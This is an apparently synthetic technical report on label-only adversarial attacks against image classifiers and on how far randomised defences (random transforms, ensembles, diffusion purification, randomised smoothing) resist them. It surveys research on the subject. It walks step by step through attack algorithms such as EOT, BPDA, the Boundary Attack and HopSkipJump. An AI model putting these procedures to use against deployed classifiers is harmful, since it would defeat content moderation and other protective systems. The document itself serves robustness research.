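# Decision-based adversarial attacks on probabilistic classifiers, and how far randomised defences resist them

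## Adversarial examples, label-only access and classifiers that answer at random

A decision-based adversarial attack fools a machine-learning classifier when the attacker can see only the label it returns. The attacker starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly, such as a photograph, submits many altered copies, and uses the returned labels to find the smallest possible change that still produces a wrong label. Researchers have built such attacks since the late 2010s, and nearly all assume that the same input always gets the same label. Many real classifiers violate this assumption, some by accident and some because their owners add randomness on purpose. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) showed that one random label in twenty is enough to make the standard attacks fail, and then built an attack that works despite the noise. The rest of this report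 examines whether randomness protects a classifier or only increases the number of queries an attack needs.

### Classifiers and small changes

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For an image, the input is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. A neural network turns that list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to give a probability for every class. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

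NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction. Researchers had found such inputs for spam filters by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find them for neural networks by following the gradient, the direction in which changing the input alters the network's output fastest.

Most papers in this area measure how closely two images resemble each other by ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The two measures can rank the same changes differently. For example, a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, which is hard to see, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03 and an ℓ2 distance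 of about 1.7. Switching one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures, which makes it the larger change by ℓ∞ but the smaller by ℓ2.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, and a targeted attack aims for a particular one. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines both using a difference between two class probabilities. For an untargeted attack, this is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the true class. For a targeted attack, it is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability among the other classes. Either attack succeeds exactly when the difference is positive, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where it is zero. The attacker looks for the point closest to the original input that lies just across this boundary.

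Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds within its permitted distortion and query budget, and robust accuracy is the share on which it fails. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then fools it on 600 of those 900, clean accuracy is 90%, the attack success rate is 67% and robust accuracy is 33%. Some authors divide by all 1,000 images instead and would report a robust accuracy of 30%, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

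### What the attacker sees and what a query costs

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In the score-based setting, the attacker can only submit inputs, but gets the probabilities or logits back. If a small change to a picture of a cat lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker knows that the change helped. In the decision-based setting, also called hard-label or label-only, the reply is "cat" both times and the attacker learns almost nothing. Labels become informative only close to the decision boundary, where a slight change to the input can switch them. Decision-based attacks therefore work mostly near the boundary and need many queries.

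Chen and colleagues regard label-only access as the most practical threat model, since an outsider can usually get a label and often nothing else. Label-only attacks are also useful to defenders who worry about stronger attackers. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that researchers also run them on models they fully control when gradients are hard to compute.

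Queries take time and money. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists image labelling as free for the first 1,000 images a month and $1.50 per thousand after that. Google Cloud also sets a default limit of 1,800 label requests a minute. The first decision-based attack on deep networks, the Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, which at those rates is about $150 and just under an hour for one image. Later attacks need far fewer queries. Debenedetti and colleagues found that HopSkipJump, an attack designed by Chen and colleagues, needed a median of 1,752 queries to get within an ℓ2 distance of 10 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That comes to roughly a dollar and one minute. Noise can push the number back up. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that at high noise levels their attack may need a million queries, or about $1,500 and nine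 hours.

The risk of detection may matter more than either. Chen and colleagues point out that a provider can treat a stream of near-identical images as fraud, and many deployed classifiers exist to catch forbidden content. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore give every query a small base weight and add a much larger one if the classifier flags it, because flagged uploads can lead to throttling or a ban. In their test, more than half of HopSkipJump's queries (953 of 1,752) were flagged. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) use the example of the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day but, by their estimate, suspends an account after five to ten violations. If half of an attacker's queries were flagged, they would lose the account after about 20 posts. Most papers nevertheless report only the total number of queries, which probably understates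 how hard it would be to attack a moderated platform.

### Answers drawn at random

The classifiers described so far are deterministic. They compute probabilities internally but always return the most probable class, so the same input always gets the same label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define a probabilistic classifier as a random function that, each time it is queried, draws a label independently from a distribution over the classes that is fixed for each input. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) gives an equivalent definition, a map from inputs to probability distributions over labels. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which one label has all the probability for each input.

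Five sources of randomness recur in the experiments. Each has a setting that an experimenter can turn down until the classifier is deterministic again.

| Source | What happens at each query | Setting | Deterministic when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | With probability ν, a random other label replaces the classifier's own | Flip rate ν | ν = 0 |
| Softmax sampling | The classifier divides its logits by T, applies the softmax and draws a label from the result | Temperature T | T approaches 0 |
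| Dropout at inference | The network switches off a random share α of its units | Dropout rate α | α = 0 |
| Gaussian input noise | The defender adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value | Input noise σ | σ = 0 |
| Random cropping and resizing | The defender cuts out a random part of the image and scales it back up | Crop size | The crop is the whole image |

Lowering the temperature T makes the classifier's answers less random. With two classes whose logits differ by 2, the classifier returns the stronger class 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1, it almost never returns the weaker class.

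Researchers proposed these forms of dropout, input noise and random cropping to hinder attacks. Label flips mostly represent unintended noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention a faulty channel between classifier and attacker, human answers, and answers from a changing set of classifiers. In 2021 they thought softmax sampling was perhaps uncommon in practice. It is now routine, because language models sample their output and people use them to sort and judge text. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better, for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. Around three in ten questions never produced a dissenting verdict, while a few came close to an even split. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so part of the variation comes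 from the order rather than from sampling.

The word "independent" in the definition matters because independence lets an attacker average the noise away, and natural noise is often not independent. *HAPI* (2022), a record of 1.76 million predictions from commercial services, documents substantial changes in their performance between 2020 and 2022. Identical queries sent to these services a year apart might well get different answers, but that tells us little about queries sent a second apart. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces another kind of variation to server load. Hosted language models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, because the number of requests processed together changes the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding. This looks random to a user, but the same batch of requests would give the same result again. Kasa, Kasa and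 Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, found the same pattern in text classifiers. Exact repetition under identical conditions gave scores that were identical to the last bit, and rounding effects changed labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied.

A defender can also deliberately remove the independence between repeated answers. *ADS-C (2026)*, a method for stopping rivals from copying a model through its outputs, computes its distortion as a fixed function of the input, so repeating a query returns the same distorted answer. The drawback is that the classifier gives wrong answers to the same inputs every time. Such a classifier is deterministic, even if its answers look scrambled, and the standard attacks work on it unmodified.

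### The deterministic classifier behind the noise

Suppose a probabilistic classifier labels a picture "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3. The majority label over 11 queries is "cat" 92% of the time, and over 101 queries the chance of a "dog" majority drops to roughly 1 in 75,000. As the number of queries grows, the probability of a "cat" majority approaches 1. The most probable label wins in the same way for any other picture, unless the leading labels tie exactly. Every probabilistic classifier therefore defines a deterministic one, which returns the most probable label for each input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call this its canonical counterpart. The deterministic classifier's decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the true class and a rival are equally likely.

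Randomly flipping an ordinary classifier's labels does not move that boundary if the flip rate ν is low enough. With K classes, the classifier returns the original label with probability 1 − ν and each of the others with probability ν/(K − 1), so the original label remains the most likely answer as long as ν is below (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, a defender could replace just under 90% of the answers without moving the boundary. With two classes, the limit is one half. *Model Privacy* (2025), which studies attackers who copy a model through its answers, finds the same two-class threshold and concludes that independent label noise below it is essentially equivalent to no defence. Softmax sampling does not move the boundary either, because dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

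The other three sources can move the boundary, since they change what the network computes before it assigns a label. Suppose a strip of "dog" territory, 0.1 wide, runs through a region that the original network labels "cat". An attacker could use the strip as a nearby target. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added, only about one noisy copy in five stays inside the strip, even starting from its middle. The majority label there becomes "cat", so the strip vanishes from the majority-vote classifier. Randomised smoothing, a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee, relies on this kind of majority under noise. A long straight boundary does not move, because the noise carries equally many copies across it in each direction. How much a real network's boundary moves therefore has to be measured.

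The accuracy figures defined earlier are poorly suited to comparisons across noise levels. If 10% of labels flip, clean accuracy falls by about ten percentage points even though the boundary has not moved, and robust accuracy starts from that lower level. Noise also inflates the success rate if one wrong label counts as a success. With a flip rate of 5%, sending the unmodified original 20 times has a 64% chance of producing at least one wrong label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead use the border distance, which is the distance from the original input to the majority-vote boundary along the direction that the attack found.

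Even when the boundary stays where it was, noise makes it harder to find. At a point where the two classes have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, an attacker needs about 6,800 repeats to identify the likelier one with 95% confidence, and a decision-based attack makes most of its queries near such points. So when an attack with a budget of 1,000 queries fails against a randomised classifier, the randomness may have moved the boundary further from the input. In that case, no number of queries will make the small change that used to work succeed again. Alternatively, the boundary may not have moved and the attacker ran out of queries, in which case the protection depends on how hard it is for the attacker to make more.

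## Randomised defences against attackers who see the model, from 2017

Researchers first used randomness to defend against white-box attackers. Such an attacker uses the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true class. Starting from the original image, the attacker repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then brings the image back within the permitted distortion. This procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), defeats almost any undefended network. Randomised defences alter the classifier slightly at every query, in the hope that a change to the image that fools one version will fail on the next.

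### Resizing, cropping and dropping units

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that varies only the size and position of the image. The networks tested normally take images of 299 by 299 pixels. The defence enlarges each image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random spot on a blank canvas of 331 by 331, which allows 12,528 arrangements. On images that the networks originally classified correctly, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

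Carlini and Wagner's strong iterative attack cut one network's accuracy from 100% to 0%, but with the random layers in place the network still labelled 96.9% of the attacked images correctly. In a smaller test, resizing the images by a single pixel was enough to give 97.8% accuracy. Xie and colleagues argued that an attack that takes many small steps overfits to the exact network it runs on, so its changes to the image stop working once the pixels shift. They combined the defence with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

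When the attacker optimised against 21 fixed arrangements at once, though, Xie and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 62.9% under the Carlini and Wagner attack and to 32.8% under an attack that takes one large step. They considered an attack on all 12,528 arrangements computationally impossible.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, altered the image more heavily. One of their defences classifies 30 random crops and averages the predictions. Another discards about half the pixels at random and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits the rest. A third, image quilting, rebuilds the picture using a database of a million small patches of clean photographs, in some experiments choosing at random among the ten closest matches. With these defences, networks trained on transformed images correctly labelled up to half of the attacked images.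 Guo and colleagues called randomness "particularly crucial", because the attacker needs one change that works for every image the defence might produce. But the attackers in their tests had access to the network and did not know about the defence.

Other defences put the randomness inside the network. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, argued from game theory that the best strategy against an opponent is generally random. Their defence switches off a random set of units, mostly those with small activations, and scales up the rest to compensate. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes two similar defences. Defensive dropout drops units with equal probability whatever their activation, and the other defence adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer.

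### Averaging over the randomness

None of these evaluations included a many-step attacker who knew the defence and allowed for the whole range of its randomness. The method for such an attack, expectation over transformation (EOT), came from work on a different problem. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed it to make objects that fool a classifier from any angle and in any light. They used it to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. They also altered ordinary images so that they received a chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random rotations, rescalings and similar distortions.

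EOT replaces the loss for one random version of the classifier with the average loss over all versions. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, ∇E[L] = E[∇L], so the attacker can estimate it from a sample:

1. Draw k random transformations, or k random states of the network.
2. For each draw, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, back through the network and the transformation.
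3. Average the k gradients.
4. Move the image a small step in the averaged direction and pull it back inside the permitted distortion.
5. Repeat with k fresh draws.

The attacker that Xie and colleagues simulated used the same 21 arrangements throughout, so it found changes that suited those 21. Drawing new arrangements at every step prevents this overfitting. The attacker does not need to try all 12,528, because a random sample represents them well enough.

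Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, round values off and so have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the image through the real defence but computes the gradient as if a similar, smooth function had been used instead. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence returns nearly the same image it received, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged.

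*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied these methods to nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The attacker knew how each defence drew its random values but not which values it would draw. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient hard to use, and the attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

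Averaging gradients reduced accuracy against random resizing and padding from 32.8% to 0% with an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.031, about 8/255. Averaging alone also defeated random cropping. Against pixel dropping and quilting, the attack needed BPDA in addition to averaging, and it reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest distortion Guo and colleagues had considered. Against stochastic activation pruning, Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced accuracy to 9% at a distortion of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

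The result for resizing held even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the changed image wrong in all ten out of ten trials. The image must therefore have crossed the majority-vote boundary rather than succeeded through a lucky draw, which means the boundary was still easy to reach despite the defence.

The result for stochastic activation pruning was unsound. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), Dhillon and Carlini explained that Carlini's copy of the defence left out a step that averages many passes through the network. To keep the copy accurate on clean images, he had made it drop fewer units than the real defence. Against the correct version, the attack failed on most images even after 10,000 steps. But changes computed on the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini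 therefore ran each image through the randomised network, took the gradient from the undefended one, and brought accuracy down to 0.1%. The defence still failed, but not to an attack based on averaging. Random dropping had spoiled the gradient but apparently left the decision boundary close to the undefended network's.

For several defences, averaging was not even necessary. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the earlier attacks with only one random draw per step. They defeated random resizing every time with 200 gradient computations, where the original attack had used 30,000. Against one of the defences by Guo and colleagues, they succeeded 99% of the time with 1,000 instead of 30,000. An attack that takes many small steps already averages over the draws it meets along the way. (Their similar result for stochastic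 activation pruning relied on the published 2018 code, so it may share the fault just described.)

### More randomness

Raff and colleagues responded in 2019 by adding more randomness. Their defence, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), applies randomly selected transformations, such as swirls, noise, colour changes and JPEG compression, in random order. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. They tested BaRT with expectation over transformation (EOT), but relied on backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for the gradients.

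Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, showed that BaRT's measured robustness depends heavily on how the attack computes gradients through the transformations. They rebuilt BaRT and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, allowing changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value. It classified 88.1% of unmodified images correctly. When the attack used neural networks to approximate most of the transformations, as in the original evaluation, robust accuracy was 52.3%. Using exact gradients wherever they existed lowered it to 25.2%. Even computing gradients as if every transformation did nothing worked better than using the trained networks, lowering robust accuracy to 36.5%. One likely reason is that each network could carry information across only about ten pixels, whereas a random crop can move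 part of the image much further.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defence they could by automatically searching over the settings of transformations that have exact gradients. Standard EOT made the defence look successful, leaving 70.8% robust accuracy, but their own attack left only 6.3%. Their attack averages the logits over the draws before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and carries some of the direction of earlier steps into each new one. These changes make it less sensitive to noise in the gradient, though it still needed more than a thousand steps for accuracy to level off.

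The tuned defence did better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 29.9% accuracy under attack. But a deterministic network with adversarial training reached 45.3%.

Athalye and colleagues argue that requiring a thousand steps does not protect a classifier from white-box attackers, because a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. That seems right when the attacker has a copy of the model and computing is cheap. It is much less obvious when each step requires queries to somebody else's server.

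Gao and colleagues also offered a reason why more randomness does not help. A defender has to train the network to give the right label despite the random transformations, or it becomes useless on clean images. The better the network copes, the less difference the transformations make to anything, including an attack. They proved this in a simple setting where each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and centred on +1 or −1 according to its class. The classifier reports the sign, and the attacker may shift the number by a fixed amount. The defence adds normal noise with mean 1. For a permitted shift of 0.5 and noise with standard deviation 1, their formulas give:

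| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Noise added, threshold unchanged | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Noise added, threshold retrained | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Noise added, retrained, majority vote | 84% | 82% | 69% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of correct answers that survive an attack, and by that measure the noise helps a little. But under attack, the randomised classifier gets a smaller share of all inputs right than the undefended one. The noise seems to help because it makes the classifier wrong about many vulnerable inputs before any attack, and the measure excludes those inputs. Retraining and voting restore the lost accuracy but also remove the gain. The same happened with real networks. When Gao and colleagues trained a network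 on images altered by up to six BaRT transformations, clean accuracy rose above 90% and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

### When averaging misleads the attacker

A randomised ensemble holds several networks and picks one at random for each query. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues also used game theory to argue that randomised classifiers can be more robust than any deterministic one. A two-network ensemble built by their method reached 61.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an averaged-gradient attack, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network.

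In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) traced the gain to a flaw in the attack. Suppose one network's boundary lies 0.9 to the right of the input, the other's lies 0.9 above it, and the attacker may move the input by 1. Moving straight right fools the first network, and therefore the ensemble half the time. But the averaged gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal move of length 1 goes only 0.71 right and 0.71 up, so it crosses neither boundary.

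Their attack takes the networks one at a time. It computes the shortest change that would fool the current network, blends it with the change found so far, and keeps the result if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. The attack lowered the ensemble's robust accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%, below that of the single network. The ensemble also did worse than the single network on the three other datasets they tried. On ImageNet, it scored 35.9% under the averaged attack and 19.5% under theirs, against 24.3% for the single network.

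These ensembles pick the adversarially trained network about nine times in ten, so the majority label is always that network's label and the majority-vote boundary is the same as that network's own. The second network only added wrong answers, and under the stronger attack the best policy was never to use it. This does not rule out better ensembles. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions under which randomised ensembles can help and proposes a way to train them.

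### Diffusion purification

Much of the recent work on randomised defences uses diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise in many small steps. The defender adds noise to each submitted image, ideally enough to mask the attacker's change, then uses the diffusion model to clean the image before classifying it. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that an early version, DiffPure, would take substantial effort to evaluate. An attacker has to compute a gradient back through the entire cleaning process, which can take several hundred steps according to *NADD* (2026), itself a proposal for such a defence. The attacker also has to average over repeated runs, since each produces a somewhat different image.

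*AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another purifier, cites three studies that found that AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, overestimates the robustness of purification defences. Sitawarin and colleagues had already found the same problem with random transformations, where accuracy was 85.5% under AutoAttack but 6.3% under their own attack. Newer evaluations save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which makes exact gradients practical to compute. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purification defences as particularly vulnerable once attackers have accurate gradients.

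It is harder to say how vulnerable purifiers are. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a small experiment that attacked a purifier using only nine cleaning steps, starting from 64 correctly classified images. After 100 iterations, worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. But the purifier's output varies, which sometimes causes errors on images that it usually gets right, so the worst-case count probably overstates how reliably the attack works.

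*PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness from the test by fixing the random seed and giving it to the attacker, and reports better robustness than earlier purifiers. This is a sensible way to check that a defence does not depend on keeping its random choices secret. However, the attack relies on BPDA, which approximates gradients, and attacks using approximate gradients made BaRT look far stronger than it was.

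The most recent evaluation, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), concerns AI agents that act on screenshots of web pages. Its attack computes exact gradients through the cleaning steps and averages them over noise draws. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another, so at least in the second case the original attack had stopped too early. In a test on ten pages with changes of up to 128/255, half the full range of pixel values, accuracy with the two purifiers was still 30% and 35%. Athalye and colleagues treat an attack's failure at very large distortions as a sign that it is working badly, so the newest figures may still overstate how robust the defences are. Purifiers change an image substantially and could well move the decision boundary, but the published tests do not yet show how far.

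### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but its protection does not depend on the noise being unpredictable. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) constructs a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x. g is deterministic because it is defined by this majority vote over the noise.

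Suppose that f returns the leading class with probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two classes, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, a leading class with probability 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and one with probability 0.99 gives 1.16.

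The two-class proof is a worst-case argument. For a given change to the input x, among all classifiers f that return the leading class with probability p_A around x, the one most easily fooled has a straight boundary perpendicular to that change. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x, and the majority switches only when the changed input crosses it. Because this is the worst case, the certificate holds for any f with the same p_A, whatever its internal structure.

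On ImageNet, a classifier smoothed with noise of σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly. For 49% of images, the label was both correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. Extending the guarantee to 3.0 required σ = 1.0, which reduced clean accuracy to 44%, and the guarantee covered only 12% of images. The noise is much larger than the changes it guards against. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194.

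The guarantee is a minimum distance from the input to the majority-vote boundary, so it covers every shorter change, even if the attacker has the weights, averages gradients or makes a billion queries. In practice the defender can only estimate the majority by sampling, which leaves a small chance of error, and a single noisy answer has no guarantee. The radius also shrinks in proportion to the noise, so defenders who add small amounts of noise to frustrate query attacks get only a small guaranteed radius. At σ = 0.01, a leading class with probability 0.99 gets a radius of 0.023.

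Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing does not move a single straight boundary. The one-number example from Gao and colleagues has such a boundary, so majority voting there reproduced the undefended classifier. The example does not show that voting is useless for networks with curved boundaries.

### Attackers who can only query

All the white-box attacks described here use gradients, which give the attacker a number for every pixel value at each random draw, while a decision-based attacker gets only one label. If randomness can hide a gradient, even temporarily, from an attacker who holds the weights, it might be a much greater obstacle to one who has to infer the boundary from labels. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports an earlier claim that randomisation is the most common reason for gradient-free attacks to fail, and points out that BaRT's designers had not tested it against black-box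 attackers.

Gao and colleagues criticised random transformations but still thought they make attacks harder for someone with few queries, because noise disrupts the search for a change that works consistently. They added that such an attacker might work out which transformations the defender uses and average over them on a private copy. The white-box results suggest that most of these defences left a decision boundary close to the image, but an attacker who sees only labels still has to find it. Many researchers therefore still believed that randomness could stop attackers who can only query, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set out to test this belief with PopSkipJump.

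## HopSkipJump: attacking a deterministic classifier through its labels, 2017 to 2020

PopSkipJump is a modified version of HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues released in 2019. HopSkipJump improved on the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge presented in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) as the first effective label-only attack on deep networks and natural photographs. Both older attacks assume a deterministic classifier. They start from an image that already gets a wrong label and bring it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Most earlier attacks instead changed the original gradually until its label switched, which is hard to do with labels alone because they give almost no information far from the boundary.

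### The Boundary Attack

Call an image adversarial if its label counts as a success for the attacker. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw random pixel values until they get an adversarial image. For a targeted attack, they start from any image that the classifier assigns to the target class. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Move the image in a random direction by a small fraction of its distance from the original.
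2. Pull it back to its previous distance from the original, so that it has only moved sideways, and query it.
3. If it is still adversarial, move it slightly towards the original and query it again.
4. Keep the new image if it is adversarial, and otherwise go back to the old one.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all sideways moves should end on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the boundary is curved at that scale, and the attack shortens its sideways steps. It adjusts the size of the move towards the original in a similar way, and has converged once that size shrinks to zero.

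The Boundary Attack did about as well as white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack, both of which use gradients. It also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, one for recognising brands and one for recognising celebrities, though most images there needed much larger changes.

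But the attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, whereas DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. An attacker who accepts a barely visible change can stop much sooner.

The attacker learns very little from most of these queries. When a sideways move crosses the boundary, the reply shows roughly which way the boundary lies, but the attack discards the image and draws its next direction without using that information. Accepted moves are not very efficient either, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that would help most.

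### One iteration of HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, also uses the rejected images. It queries a batch of random points around one boundary point and estimates the boundary normal from all their labels, right and wrong. Maho (2021) notes in *SurFree* that the method's ingredients had already appeared in research on digital watermarks going back to 1997, and that HopSkipJump closely resembles that field's Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack.

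Here x* is the original image and d is its number of pixel values. The attacker uses the label of an image x to determine φ(x), which is +1 if x is adversarial and −1 if it is not. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues find a starting point by blending the original with more and more random noise until the label changes.

Iteration t begins with a binary search along the line between an adversarial image x̃ and the original image x*, which lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint of the interval. If the midpoint is adversarial, it replaces the adversarial end; otherwise, it replaces the other end. The attacker repeats this until the interval is shorter than a fraction θ of the full line, then takes the adversarial end as the boundary point x_t.

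Next comes the estimate of the boundary normal. The attacker draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1, queries a point at distance δ from x_t in each direction, and computes

g = (1/B) × Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b.

The directions of adversarial test points enter the average unchanged, and those of the other test points are reversed because the adversarial side probably lies the opposite way. Every term then points at least slightly towards the adversarial side, while the sideways parts tend to cancel.

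The search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one label may be more common than the other. Suppose 70 of 100 test points are adversarial. The average label φ̄ is then 0.4, and this constant part of the labels carries no information about direction, only the random sum of the directions drawn. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract it:

g = (1/(B − 1)) × Σ (φ(x_t + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b.

In this example, adversarial points get a weight of 0.6 and the others −1.4, so the weights sum to zero.

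Finally, the attacker moves from x_t in the estimated direction by a step ξ and queries the new point. If that point is not adversarial, the attacker halves the step and tries again. Halving eventually works because x_t is itself adversarial and a short enough step stays on the same side of the boundary. The resulting adversarial point becomes x̃ for the next iteration, where a binary search brings it back to the boundary.

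The step usually moves the image further from the original but deeper into the adversarial region, so the line back to the original crosses the boundary at a different point, usually one closer to the original.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, ignore their usual limits, and put the original at (0, 0). The classifier gives a wrong label to everything above the horizontal line at height 1. The closest adversarial points are therefore around (0, 1), at a distance of 1. The binary search has just ended at (2, 1), which is 2.24 away from the original. The attacker now tests four directions:

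| Direction u | Test point | φ | φ × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8) | Above the line | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Above the line | +1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | Below the line | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | Below the line | −1 | (0.96, 0.28) |

The last column averages to (0.14, 0.62). The true normal points straight up, so the estimate is off by 13 degrees. (Two labels are positive and two negative, so φ̄ is zero and subtracting it would not change the direction.)

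In the first iteration, the step is as long as the current distance, 2.24, and moves the attacker to (2.49, 3.18), which is above the boundary and therefore adversarial. The straight segment from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.78, 1), at a distance of 1.27. With the exact normal, the distance would have been 1.18, so the error added only 0.09. One more iteration with an exact normal would reduce the distance to 1.08.

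Estimates are much rougher in high dimensions. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, a random direction of length 1 has a component of only about 0.8/√d, or 0.014, along the normal. Over a batch of 100 labels, these components add up to about 1.4 in the right direction. The sideways parts partly cancel, but their sum still has a length of about 10, so the estimate is about 82 degrees from the true normal. It is still about ten times better aligned than a typical single random direction, and the attack makes progress by repeating such steps.

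### Why the steps have these sizes

Chen and colleagues describe the attack as free of hyperparameters because their analysis suggests how its main quantities should scale. For ℓ2 distance, they are:

| Quantity | Formula | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search threshold θ | d^(−3/2) | 1/170,000, reached in 18 queries | 1/58,000,000, reached in 26 queries |
| Sampling radius δ | Distance / d | 0.00033 × distance | 0.0000066 × distance |
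| Batch size B | 100√t | 100 at t = 1, 500 at t = 25 | The same |
| First step tried, ξ | Distance / √t | All of the distance at t = 1, a fifth at t = 25 | The same |

The sampling radius δ has to be small because the decision boundary curves. Labels from a large ball would reflect the boundary's average shape rather than its direction at x_t. The error from curvature grows with δ × d, so Chen and colleagues make δ proportional to 1/d.

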